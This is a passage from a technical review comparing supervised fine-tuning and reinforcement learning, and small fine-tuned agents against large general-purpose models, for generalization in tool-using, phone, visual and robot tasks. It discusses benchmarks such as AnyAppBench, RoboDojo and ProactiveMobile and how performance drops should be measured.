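They also proved a theorem about a much simpler model with a single attention layer (the component that sets how much weight each input word gets). Each question has $K$ correct answers, one for each solution method. The prompt contains a cue for each method, mixed with filler words. The link between each cue and its answer is already built into the model, so training only has to shift attention from the filler to the cues. In the SFT data, one common method makes up a fixed share of the examples, while the share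 of every other method shrinks toward zero as $K$ grows. Training consists of one large update.

Both SFT and RL then learn to answer the training questions almost perfectly. In the unfamiliar test, each prompt contains the cue for only one method, so only one answer is correct. Let $p$ be that method's share of the SFT examples for the question. For large $K$, the theorem says:

- After RL, the probability of a wrong answer is at most a constant times $1/K^3$, whichever methods the test uses.
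- After SFT, the same bound holds if every method in the test has $p \ge 1/\log K$.
- If every method in the test has $p \le 1/K$, the SFT model is right at most half the time.

SFT generalizes to methods that the training data covers well but does poorly on those it barely covers. The theorem does not determine how SFT performs between the two thresholds.

"Covers well" is a demanding condition. The methods' shares of the data add up to 1, so at most $\log K$ methods can reach the upper threshold. For a question with 1,000 methods, the threshold would be about 14%, and at most six methods could meet it. Because one common method takes a fixed share, the average share of the others must fall below $1/K$, where the theorem predicts failure. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SFT can match RL across all methods. It also concerns each method's *share* of the data, and collecting more solutions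 from the same source raises a rare method's count without systematically raising its share, so the link to the experiments with larger datasets is suggestive at best.

RL's perfect results depend on the generous assumptions that the model begins with no preference among the methods and that training uses the exact average reward over all possible answers. A real model has strong preferences and learns from a handful of attempts, so it can't be rewarded for a rare method until it happens to try it. Every cue in the test also appeared in the training prompts. The theorem is about choosing among known methods, but an agent in an unfamiliar app may need one it has never encountered.

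### Agents whose tools change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on text-based agents that call software tools to look up places and do calculations. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with either SFT or RL until both versions were nearly perfect on the familiar tasks, then changed the tools.

Changed names hurt the SFT agent more. In one test, each tool's name became a random code, so the agent had to read the description to find out what the tool did. In another, a familiar name stayed but the description now forbade using the tool. The SFT agent called wrong tools much more often than the RL agent in both tests, and it got worse as training continued. The RL agent declined too, but less. (Among the screen agents in Agent-ScanKit, Cheng and colleagues found that SFT agents outperformed RL ones, though those agents also differed in their training data.)

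The RL agent was also better at switching tools when a tool's reply told it to. The SFT agent tended to carry on as if the call had worked, which makes sense if every call in its demonstrations succeeded. Both agents did much worse when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to be used, often sticking to the old order although the documentation stated the new one. When a necessary tool broke down with no substitute, both usually made up an answer, though the RL agent often noted the failure first. Its training had never included a task for which giving up was the right response.

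Lv and colleagues then kept SFT and changed its data. They altered 30% of the trajectories by rewording tool names and descriptions, inserting unexpected replies together with a suitable correction, and adding breakdowns after which the agent should stop. The first three rows show the change in accuracy relative to familiar tasks:

| Test | Ordinary SFT | SFT with altered trajectories |
|---|---|---|
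| Familiar name, use forbidden | −50.4 points | −4.1 points |
| Reply says to use another tool | −45.3 points | −5.3 points |
| Order of tools reversed | −28.0 points | −9.8 points |
| Tool breaks down, agent correctly refuses | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Much of this improvement comes from training on situations like those in the evaluation, since the altered trajectories included similar breakdowns and redirections. Training on breakdowns alone raised correct refusals to 99.2% but did little for the other results. Similarity to the evaluation doesn't explain the gain on reversed tool order, where rewording the tools alone cut the loss from 28.0 to 10.6 points. An agent that has to read the descriptions to find the right tool is apparently also more likely to notice what they say about the order.

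### Narrow training on images

Agents that work from screenshots also have to perceive their surroundings, and two studies of simple visual tasks suggest that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning makes this easy.

In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) expected a model that builds towers by trial and error (RL) to learn more than one that copies correct answers (SFT), because children learn about physical objects by handling them. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures of block towers with one misplaced block. In one task, the model judges whether the tower is stable. In the others, it says how far to move the misplaced block, which sits either on top of the tower or on the floor beside it. Both SFT and RL brought the model close to a perfect score on nearly every task it trained on.

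Training on one task transferred only slightly to others. After learning to center the top block, the model judged stability correctly 78.8% of the time with RL and 62.4% with SFT. The model was already above chance before training, and centering a block and judging its stability both depend on how far it is from the center. The same training did not help when the block started on the floor, although the model still only had to state a horizontal distance. The average reward on that task was slightly below zero for both methods, out of a possible 20.

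SFT did much better than RL in another comparison. Models trained to give a horizontal and a vertical distance for the block on the floor then had to give only the horizontal one. The SFT model scored 19.3 out of 20, while the RL model scored 5.4, largely because it kept giving two numbers. On photographs of real wooden towers, the models trained to judge stability were right 59% of the time with SFT and 60% with RL.

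The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B generalized only in that same step from two distances to one. But it had still learned something useful. After training to center the top block, it needed only five steps of SFT on the stability task to beat random guessing, while the original model needed 25. Part of this advantage came from familiarity with the answer format, but the original model remained less accurate even after it had learned the format. So a test without further training can miss knowledge that would make the next task quicker to learn. The difference between the two models is also a reason not to draw conclusions about SFT or RL from a single base model.

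Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, used only SFT and varied the form of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 small maps, from 3×3 to 6×6 squares, on which a player must reach a treasure without falling into a lake, and tested it on maps of up to 10×10. Many large maps still have the treasure close to the player, so one test used only maps on which the treasure was farther away than in any training example.

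| Map given as | Reasoning in the training data | Familiar sizes | Larger maps | Larger maps, distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Image | Description of each choice | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Coordinates | Description of each choice | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | Description and updated coordinates | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Coordinates | Same, with every shortest route | 93% | 95% | 91% |

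The model almost never reached a distant treasure when given images. It could when given coordinates, but only if its reasoning restated the player's position after every move; describing each choice in words was not enough. Restating the position probably helps because it breaks a long route into single moves, each similar to one in training. Reasoning traces also helped Lin and colleagues' models, and these results suggest that what the traces record matters more than whether they are present.

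The last row used the same 1,000 maps, but the training data included every shortest route instead of one per map. This raised success with distant treasures from 83% to 91%. When Neuhaus and colleagues fixed the map size at 10×10 and varied only the distance, the improvement was much larger, from 55% to 85%. That is good evidence for the idea behind the coverage theorem, since only the variety of solutions grew.

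On larger maps where even the shortest route required moves in all four directions, a model trained on single routes succeeded 2% of the time. A model trained to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm succeeded 17% of the time, and training on another 1,000 maps of this kind raised that to 55%. Nothing worked in the first two rows of the table, which are the relevant ones for agents that work from screenshots.

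### How much depends on the algorithm

Lin and colleagues' Sokoban results give the fairest estimate of the difference between SFT and RL, because one SFT model and the RL model both reasoned in writing and both apparently trained with a fixed prompt. With renamed commands, Qwen scored 58% after SFT and 67% after RL. On the card game with new values, it scored 86% after SFT and 80% after RL. Changing the SFT data had far larger effects: varied prompts raised the Sokoban score from 0% to 88%, and reasoning traces raised the card score from 6% to 86%. These are single runs of one model on two puzzles, but the altered tool trajectories and the map experiments support the same conclusion. On this evidence, stopping time matters less than either the SFT data or the choice between SFT and RL. It determined which method scored higher in Jin and colleagues' comparisons, but changed scores on their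 broader benchmarks by only about 4 points.

RL is still important because it is a good way to produce the right data. It generates many solutions to each problem, in the model's own style, and learns nothing from problems that are currently too hard. Lin and Hou and their colleagues matched RL by using SFT on such solutions from RL-trained models. A developer who has only one demonstration per task, and no RL-trained model to collect solutions from, should expect RL to generalize better than SFT.

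But RL adds variety only to the solutions. It doesn't rename the tools, reverse their order or move the block to the floor. An agent trained in one environment encounters only that environment under either method, so whoever designs the training tasks has to supply that kind of variety. These limits would explain why RL helped so little in the reversed-order test and in Xi and colleagues' experiments.

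Most of this evidence comes from puzzles, and none of it comes from agents operating real apps. A direct test would be fairly easy to run, because Gu and colleagues already have a phone agent trained with RL on 12 apps. Researchers could use SFT to train the same starting model on that agent's successful trajectories, then compare the two agents on the five apps that neither was trained on.

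## Fine-tuned small models against large general-purpose models

The experiments on training methods mostly compared copies of the same small model, but developers more often advertise that a small fine-tuned model beats a large general-purpose one. In a typical example, *GUI-360°*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters to locate items on the screens of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Each model received a screenshot and a written thought about the current step, and had to return the coordinates of the right button, cell or menu. Both fine-tuned models were right about 82% of the time, against 30% for o3 and 25% for GPT-5, two large models from OpenAI.

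### A test set from the same data

Mu and colleagues split their data into 13,750 trajectories for training and 3,439 (20%) for testing, all from the same three programs and the same automated agent. Every task starts from one of only 66 prepared documents, an average of about 260 trajectories per document. Because the researchers divided the trajectories rather than the documents, most test screenshots probably show a document that also appears in the training data. On the novelty scale for phone agents, this test is somewhere between a new instance and a new template.

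Part of the lead also predates the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, one of the two base models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 35.8%, already ahead of o3. The other, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was built for operating interfaces, scored 62.3%. About 32 points of its final 52-point lead over o3 therefore came from earlier training on other data. This is some evidence that general training on interfaces transfers to office programs, unless the earlier data included those programs.

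The test also covers only pointing, which means turning a description into screen coordinates. A low score shows a real weakness in an agent, but a much narrower one than being unable to use Excel. The agent that produced the trajectories ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and completed 26% of the tasks it attempted, using a list from Windows of the on-screen controls and their positions. When GPT-4.1 had to find the targets in the screenshots by itself, it found 11%.

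### The same goals in other apps

AnyAppBench, the phone benchmark by Tran and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether a small model keeps its lead in unfamiliar apps. It has 100 task templates in ten categories, such as calendars, contacts and maps. Of the goals, 48 come from AndroidWorld and 52 are new, such as making a to-do item repeat, forwarding a message thread or adding a city to the world clock. The researchers set each task in AndroidWorld's own app for that category and in several other apps that do the same job. The benchmark covers 52 apps, 11 from AndroidWorld and 41 new, and 520 combinations of template and app. For every combination, a script checks the result, and a person confirmed that the task is possible with the agent's six basic actions.

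Tran and colleagues tested 13 agents, 11 of which ran on the instruction alone, without a separate model to choose coordinates. Those 11 completed 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points. All 13 agents did worse in the new apps, on both old and new templates. Results varied widely between apps, and an agent could do well in one new calendar but fail almost completely in another.

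These are the success rates for five of the agents:

| Agent | AndroidWorld templates, original apps | AndroidWorld templates, new apps | New templates, original apps | New templates, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 22.5% | 32.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
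| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |

UI Voyager-4B and UI-Venus-7B are small models trained to operate interfaces. Qwen3-VL-8B is a small general-purpose model, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3.1-Pro are large ones.

The two large models also scored much lower in new apps, dropping 18.6 and 29.0 points on the AndroidWorld templates, though a model that starts at 81% can lose more points than one that starts at 21%. They may know the original apps from their training data. Tran and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows what such models were trained on, so an app that is new to AndroidWorld may not be new to the agent.

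### One agent in four conditions

The UI Voyager row is the most useful because the model's developers have described how they trained it. In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters. They made more than 7,000 training tasks from AndroidWorld's templates by changing the phone's starting state and details such as times, quantities and file names.

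They first let models attempt these tasks and used SFT on the successful attempts, repeating this for three rounds. They then found screens where a successful attempt and a failed one took different actions, and trained the model to take the successful attempt's action. The final model completed 81.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks, compared with 80.0% for humans and 63.7% for Qwen3-VL-235B, a model from the same family with almost 60 times as many parameters.

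That 81.0% is a result on new instances of familiar templates. AnyAppBench makes it possible to change the template and the app separately. The ideal comparison would be with UI Voyager's own base model, but Tran and colleagues didn't include it. The nearest substitute is Qwen3-VL-8B, its larger sibling. UI Voyager's lead over Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points, was:

| | Original apps | New apps |
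|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld templates | 33.2 | 10.9 |
| New templates | 1.8 | 3.4 |

If Qwen3-VL-8B is used as a proxy for the base model, about a third of the gain from fine-tuning remained when the app changed. A tenth or less remained when the template changed, whether or not the app also changed.

The small lead on new templates is the more striking result, because half of that test used apps in which UI Voyager had practiced extensively. The new templates are about as hard in general as AndroidWorld's. Across all 13 agents, average success in the original apps was 46.0% on AndroidWorld's templates and 45.2% on the new ones, and GPT-5.1 did better on the new ones. But UI Voyager fell from 53.9% to 23.2%. It had evidently learned to do particular tasks in those apps, but rather little about the apps themselves.

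UI Voyager's 10.9-point lead in new apps suggests that some of what it learned about the tasks transferred. But it lost 25.3 points when it moved to those apps, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.0, so most of UI Voyager's drop comes from a gain that was limited to the original apps.

Transfer to new templates was much better in Gu and colleagues' study (a ratio of 0.72), but their held-out templates came from AndroidWorld, whereas the new templates in AnyAppBench use functions that AndroidWorld doesn't use. Their test on new apps also changed the task, so it is comparable to the AnyAppBench condition where both are new. The ratio was 0.38 in their test, and UI Voyager's ratio in the AnyAppBench condition is about 0.10.

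### How good the substitute is

Qwen3-VL-8B is only a stand-in for UI Voyager's 4B base model. Their published AndroidWorld scores are close, at 47.6% for the 8B model and 45.3% for the 4B model, which suggests that UI Voyager's true gains are slightly larger than its leads over the 8B model. Two more points would barely change a lead of 33.2 points but would roughly double a lead of 1.8. Lin and colleagues also measured a lower starting score for the 4B model in their own setup, 37%. A safe reading is that the gain on new templates was small, but the comparison is too rough to estimate its size.

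The software differs too. UI Voyager was trained with eleven actions, including one that opens an app by name, while AnyAppBench passes everything to the phone through six. On the AndroidWorld templates in AnyAppBench, UI Voyager and Qwen3-VL-8B both have success rates 27 points below their published AndroidWorld scores, so UI Voyager's lead is nearly the same (33.2 points, compared with 33.4 in the published scores). All four conditions use the same software, so it doesn't by itself explain why the lead shrank from one condition to another.

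In contrast, UI-Venus-7B leads Qwen3-VL-8B by only 4.4 points on AndroidWorld's templates in the original apps, but by 11.4 on new templates in those apps and by 6.2 when both the templates and the apps are new. UI Voyager is 28.8 points ahead of UI-Venus-7B on AndroidWorld but slightly worse on new tasks in new apps, so someone who chose between the two small specialists by their AndroidWorld scores would get the weaker agent for those tasks.

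UI Voyager also did worse against larger models when the templates were new. It beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 15.5 points on AndroidWorld's templates in the original apps, but trailed it by 16.8 points on new templates. Its deficit to GPT-5.1 grew from 6.5 points to 43.4.

### Giving the agents a plan

Tran and colleagues also tested whether agents fail in new apps because they don't know what steps a task involves. Gemini-3.1-Pro read each instruction, without seeing the app, and wrote a short list of sub-goals. Then five agents that the researchers ran themselves attempted the tasks with and without the list.

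The lists of sub-goals made little difference. They raised the success rate from 37.8% to 40.9% in five of the categories and lowered it from 18.3% to 14.8% in the other five. In the first five, they seemed to help more in the original apps than in the new ones, which widened the gap between them, but the size of this effect is very uncertain. Tran and colleagues conclude that an agent can't tell from a list of sub-goals where to find each control.

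This fits the earlier results on AndroidControl, where instructions for each step helped a great deal in unseen apps. People wrote those instructions for the specific app, so they could name controls it actually had. A plan general enough for any calendar app leaves out the details that differ between calendar apps.

To identify the causes of failure more directly, the researchers had two models label every failed attempt in five of the categories. Gemini labeled most failures as planning errors, while a Qwen model labeled most as trouble locating or operating controls. The labels are not much use, because they also matched human labels only 45% of the time for Gemini and 36% for Qwen.

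### Robots in altered scenes

Robot benchmarks offer comparisons with newer large models. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with policies (models that output robot movements) that other teams had fine-tuned for RoboDojo, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for two robot arms. GPT-6 Astra receives camera images and directly commands the position of a simulated robot's grippers. Twelve of the benchmark's tasks come in a standard version and a randomized version with different backgrounds, lighting, target objects and clutter.

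| System | Standard scenes | Randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| VPP2 (fine-tuned) | 46.4% | 12.6% |
| WALL-OSS-1.0-lite (fine-tuned) | 45.4% | 30.4% |
| Awomo-0.5 (fine-tuned) | 30.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, no training | 32.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes from practice (SimplEvo) | 52.0% | 52.0% |

VPP2 leads GPT-6 Astra, which was not fine-tuned, by 13.8 points in standard scenes but trails it by 15.8 in randomized ones. WALL-OSS loses most of its lead in randomized scenes but stays 2.1 points ahead. The two policies would have looked equally good if they had been compared only in standard scenes. They come from different teams and differ in training data and design, so the table doesn't show why WALL-OSS kept a lead and VPP2 didn't.

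GPT-6 Astra is also stronger on some tasks than on others. Over all 42 RoboDojo tasks, it succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 35.0% for WALL-OSS. On the tasks that demand precision, it succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.1% for WALL-OSS. Fine-tuning on robot movements evidently teaches fine control that a general-purpose model lacks, and that control is still of some use when the background changes.

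The last row of the table shows Yao and colleagues' own method, SimplEvo, which does not change the model's parameters. GPT-6 Astra practices each task up to 15 times, and after each attempt it rewrites a short set of notes on what worked, which it then reads during the test. Written notes similarly helped Guo and colleagues' phone agents. SimplEvo's identical scores in the two kinds of scene are less impressive than they look because its practice included randomized scenes.

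A second comparison avoids that problem. On 15 tasks from another robot benchmark, EBench, Yao and colleagues separated test layouts that SimplEvo had met in practice from those it hadn't:

| System | Seen layouts | Unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra calling the fine-tuned policy π0.5 | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra calling the fine-tuned policy InternW0-Δ | 74.5% | 71.7% |
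| SimplEvo | 83.1% | 87.5% |

The labels "seen" and "unseen" refer to whether SimplEvo had practiced in a layout. GPT-6 Astra by itself had practiced in neither group and had only an outline of each task, written from one demonstration. Its 10.7-point drop in the unseen layouts therefore wasn't caused by overfitting to practice, and those layouts were probably harder. Compared with that baseline, the notes added 9.3 points in seen layouts and 24.4 in unseen ones. Some of the difference must come from the greater room for improvement in the harder layouts, but the benefit of the notes clearly didn't depend on earlier practice in the same layout. Yao and colleagues also examined the movements and found that in the typical attempt, only 11% of the commanded positions were within a centimeter of one recorded in the notes.

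In both systems in the two middle rows, GPT-6 Astra decides what to do and leaves some of the movements to a fine-tuned policy, so these results don't show how much either policy's performance would have dropped on its own.

### Robots that have to search

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports the most lopsided result. Its ten tasks take place in simulated kitchens, and each hides something the robot needs to know, such as which drawer holds the target or which of several bolts must move first. The robot has to find out by opening, lifting or trying things, and then press a button to signal that it has finished.

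The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 5,000 successful demonstrations, 500 for each task. They tested it in kitchens whose colors and materials were absent from the demonstrations, with some new arrangements of the puzzles. It succeeded in 2% of attempts at Puzzle Box, where the robot slides bolts aside to open a lid, and in none at the other nine tasks. Five large models with no training on the tasks attempted the same scenes:

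| Model | Puzzle Box | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12% | 2.0% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 2% | 0.2% |

Liu and colleagues attribute π0.5's failure to the unfamiliar scenes, but it is at least as plausible that the policy failed because it has no memory of earlier steps, a limitation they also note. The demonstrations last more than four minutes on average, and a robot that can't remember which drawers it has opened would have trouble in any kitchen, including the ones it trained in. Running the policy in the training kitchens would help separate the two explanations. If it failed there too, it never learned the tasks, and its failure in new kitchens wouldn't show whether fine-tuning transfers.

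The large models could refer back to the whole conversation, including their own earlier reasoning. They failed mostly because they stopped searching too early or decided wrongly, and only about a fifth of their failures came from clumsy execution. RoboQuest therefore tests what general-purpose models are relatively good at, unlike RoboDojo's precision tasks, which test what they are worst at. The large models' 2,500 attempts cost $21,352, or about $8.50 each, which is a good reason to want a small policy that works.

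### Newer opponents

When a small model beats a large one, the result also depends on which large model was used. In *ToolVQA*, Yin, Lei and Liu (2025) compared their model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was already old. They fine-tuned LLaVA-7B, a small multimodal model, on 21,105 generated examples of answering questions about images with tools such as a search engine, a calculator and a text reader. They then tested it on five outside datasets.

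| Dataset | LLaVA-7B | Fine-tuned LLaVA-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 41.2% | 47.0% | 36.3% |
| TallyQA | 60.1% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| InfoSeek | 5.2% | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| GTA (new tools) | 12.1% | 33.3% | 23.6% |
| TEMPLAMA (new tools) | 3.1% | 21.4% | 33.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the fine-tuned model won on all five datasets, but it lost by 12 points on TEMPLAMA. LLaVA was ahead on TextVQA before the fine-tuning.

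The fine-tuned model's gains over the original model are better evidence of transfer than its wins over a larger one. The gains average 11.6 points on the outside datasets, 66% of the 17.6-point gain on ToolVQA's own test. Part of this improvement comes from learning to call a tool at all, a skill that is useful with any tool. On ToolVQA's test, all 9,684 of the original model's tool calls produced errors, while the fine-tuned model made 4,311 calls with 617 errors. A stronger large model was also available for comparison. On ToolVQA's own test, the fine-tuned model scored 18.8%, about the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's 18.4%, but a version of GPT-4o scored 35.0% with the same tools.

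Results on the phone benchmark *ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reversed several times within months. *ProactiveMobile* tests whether models can predict what a phone's owner would want next. The model receives a description of the user, the phone and the surroundings, plus a record of recent activity. It responds with a sequence of function calls, chosen from a list of 63, that must exactly match one of up to three accepted answers. It may also have to recognize that no help is needed.

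Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which then succeeded in 19.2% of cases, ahead of o1 (15.7%), Gemini-2.5-Pro (8.9%) and GPT-5 (7.4%). According to the supplement to *ProactiveMobile*, fine-tuning raised its score from 4.5% to 50.9% on a measure that gives partial credit for choosing some of the right functions. But training and test use the same 14 kinds of situation and the same list of functions, so this comparison again favors the small model.

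Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive Before Reasoning*, ran newer models on the same test set:

| Model | Screenshot cases | Text cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues' 7B model | 15.6% | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| o3 | 17.3% | 44.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.8% | 48.7% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.4% | 49.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.0% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 14.9% | 54.3% | 34.6% |

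GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 easily beat the original fine-tuned model. A newer small model fine-tuned on the same training set performed about as well as GPT-5.5, scoring slightly lower when recent activity was provided as screenshots and slightly higher when it was provided as text.

The result for o3 casts doubt on the original win for fine-tuning. OpenAI released o3 before GPT-5, yet o3 scored 30.9% here and GPT-5 scored 7.4% in the first study. A difference in ability is unlikely to explain a fourfold advantage for the older model. Differences in prompts or required answer formats could easily account for it, since exact matching counts a correct idea in the wrong format as a failure. Fine-tuned models rarely have this problem because they learn the format from thousands of examples.

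The base model mattered as much as the fine-tuning data. Ding and colleagues used the same examples, prompts and settings to train UI-TARS-7B-DPO, a model already specialized in operating interfaces, and it reached only 9.2%. They also built a system that puts a small filter in front of a fine-tuned 9B model to decide when help is needed, and it reached 41.2%, the best result on the benchmark. They report good scores on a second benchmark to show that this system generalizes, but they first retrained both parts on that benchmark's training data. The scores are therefore evidence that the design works elsewhere, but they don't test whether a trained model works on a new benchmark without retraining.

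## What a gap between a small and a large model shows

In the robot comparison by Yao and colleagues, the fine-tuned policy VPP2 beat GPT-6 Astra in standard scenes and lost to it in randomized ones. Results like this raise three separate questions: which model is better on unseen tasks, whose performance drops more when the tasks become unfamiliar, and what fine-tuning added. The answers can differ, and only a comparison between the small model and its own base can show what fine-tuning added. The gap between the small and large models is therefore not enough to conclude that scale leads to generalization and fine-tuning to memorization.

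Lù and Reddy's work on web agents is a good example because they also evaluated a larger model from the same family without fine-tuning it.

| Model | WebArena (training sites) | Average of the four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 41.5% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, base | 41.5% | 46.1% |

In the last two rows, the models are level on the training sites, and the larger one is 5 points ahead elsewhere. These rows alone fit the simple conclusion, but the 9B model trailed by 14 points on the other benchmarks before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning closed almost two-thirds of the gap. The larger model is better on unseen tasks, but the smaller one still learned a lot that transfers.

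The fine-tuned model trails most clearly, in relative terms, on WorkArena++ L2, the longer ServiceNow tasks, where it completed 9.7% and the 27B model 18.9%. Lù and Reddy attribute this to the larger model's capacity for long tasks. Their breakdown suggests something narrower. The 27B model's lead is 17 tasks, and 13 of those come from a group of 26 tasks labeled infeasible, where it succeeded half the time and the fine-tuned model never did. On the tasks that involve filtering, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead, at 33.3% to 31.0%. (The category figures differ from the published totals by a task or two.)

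The fine-tuned model was trained only on successful trajectories, on tasks written from what was on the sites, so it probably had little practice reporting that a task can't be done. The same training might therefore make the 27B model worse at this too, but Lù and Reddy didn't fine-tune it.

### Measuring a drop

Which model loses more can depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original score. On the templates that AnyAppBench took from AndroidWorld, Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 81.1% in the original apps to 52.1% in new ones, and UI Voyager-4B fell from 53.9% to 28.6%. Gemini lost more percentage points (29.0 against 25.3) but kept a larger share of its original score (64% against 53%).

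A third measure is the drop in log-odds. If $p$ is the success rate, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, the number of successes per failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Gemini's odds fell from 4.3 to 1.1 and UI Voyager's from 1.2 to 0.4. Gemini again lost more, with a drop of 1.37 in log-odds compared with 1.07 for UI Voyager.

Points lost are the easiest to interpret, since they give the number of extra failures per hundred tasks. But a model that starts at 20% can't lose more than 20 points. The share kept adjusts for the starting score but doesn't reflect how much the failure rate grows. A fall from 100% to 90% and a fall from 10% to 9% both count as keeping 90%, though failures rise from 0% to 10% in the first case and only from 90% to 91% in the second. Log-odds give more weight to changes near the top and bottom of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts for as much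 as going from 50% to 67%. They are undefined at 0% and 100%, and noisy near those limits.

None of the three measures corrects for floor effects. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 20.7% to 17.7%, which makes it look more robust than Gemini on every measure. But many of the tasks a weak agent completes may be easy in any app. Suppose every agent can complete 15 of 100 tasks in any app. An agent that falls from 20% to 17.5% then keeps 88% of its score but loses half of the 5 points it could lose.

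The ranking also depends on what changes. The new templates in AnyAppBench are about as hard on average as AndroidWorld's, so one can compare each model's score on the old templates in the original apps with its scores in the other three conditions.

| What is new | Model | Points lost | Share kept | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 29.0 | 64% | 1.37 |
| App | UI Voyager-4B | 25.3 | 53% | 1.07 |
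| Template | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2.1 | 97% | 0.13 |
| Template | UI Voyager-4B | 30.7 | 43% | 1.35 |
| Both | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 22.2 | 73% | 1.10 |
| Both | UI Voyager-4B | 34.8 | 35% | 1.60 |

When the template changes, UI Voyager loses more on every measure, as expected from its training on AndroidWorld's templates. The measures give conflicting results only when the app alone changes.

Research on image classifiers offers another approach, which is to ask how much a model with a given starting score usually loses. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) fits a line to the log-odds of many ordinary models on a familiar and an altered test. Researchers chose log-odds because they gave the straightest lines. The expected score on the altered test, for a model that scores $x$ on the familiar one, is

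$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where logit converts a score to log-odds, expit converts it back, and $w$ and $b$ describe the line. A model's "effective robustness" is its actual score minus $\beta(x)$.

For agents, it is hard to decide which ones count as ordinary. A line fitted to the other 11 agents in AnyAppBench predicts about 39% for UI Voyager in new apps and 64% for Gemini. UI Voyager falls short of its prediction by 11 points and Gemini by 12. Two of those 11 agents combine a large model with a separate model that chooses where to tap. Without those two, UI Voyager falls short by 7 points and Gemini by 5, so UI Voyager has the larger shortfall instead of Gemini.

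This method also assumes that the familiar test is equally familiar to every model. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses the case where it isn't by plotting classifiers trained on two different image collections against a familiar test from each. AndroidWorld's original apps are familiar to UI Voyager but may not be familiar to Gemini.

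### What else differs between the models

A large model's undisclosed training data can bias the comparison in either direction. The model's drop will be too small if it trained on the supposedly new apps, and too large if it trained on the original ones, perhaps because AndroidWorld is a popular benchmark. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty for language models in general. A model whose original training was varied enough may need little fine-tuning to handle unfamiliar inputs, and without knowing the data it is hard to tell which stage of training produced that ability.

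Companies sell large models partly as agents and very probably train them to use screens and tools, so a "general-purpose" model may have had more practice with phones than the small specialist. Tran and colleagues tested two sizes of UI-Venus, an openly available agent trained to operate interfaces, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The larger one led by 8.6 points in the original apps, on both old and new templates, but by only 2.2 and 3.1 points in new apps. If scale were what made agents generalize, the lead should have shrunk less.

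The software around a model also affects its score. For *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 17 environments for multimodal models, including mazes, jigsaw puzzles and a simulated robot arm. When they drew four of the puzzles with text characters instead of images, GPT-5's success rate rose in most of them, often tripling or quadrupling. The models generally did best when they could see about four recent turns, and worse when they could see the full history. Such choices can lower the score of a large model used without further training, as the answer format may have done in *ProactiveMobile*.

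An awkward format can lower a model's score by different amounts on familiar and unfamiliar tests, which changes its drop. Some agents in AnyAppBench use a second model to choose where to tap. When Gemini-3.1-Pro did the planning, adding this second model shrank its drop on AndroidWorld's templates from 29.0 points to 12.8, but increased its drop on the new templates from 20.1 to 27.3. Step limits can also distort the drop, because AnyAppBench gives each template the same limit in every app, although the same job can take more steps in some apps than in others.

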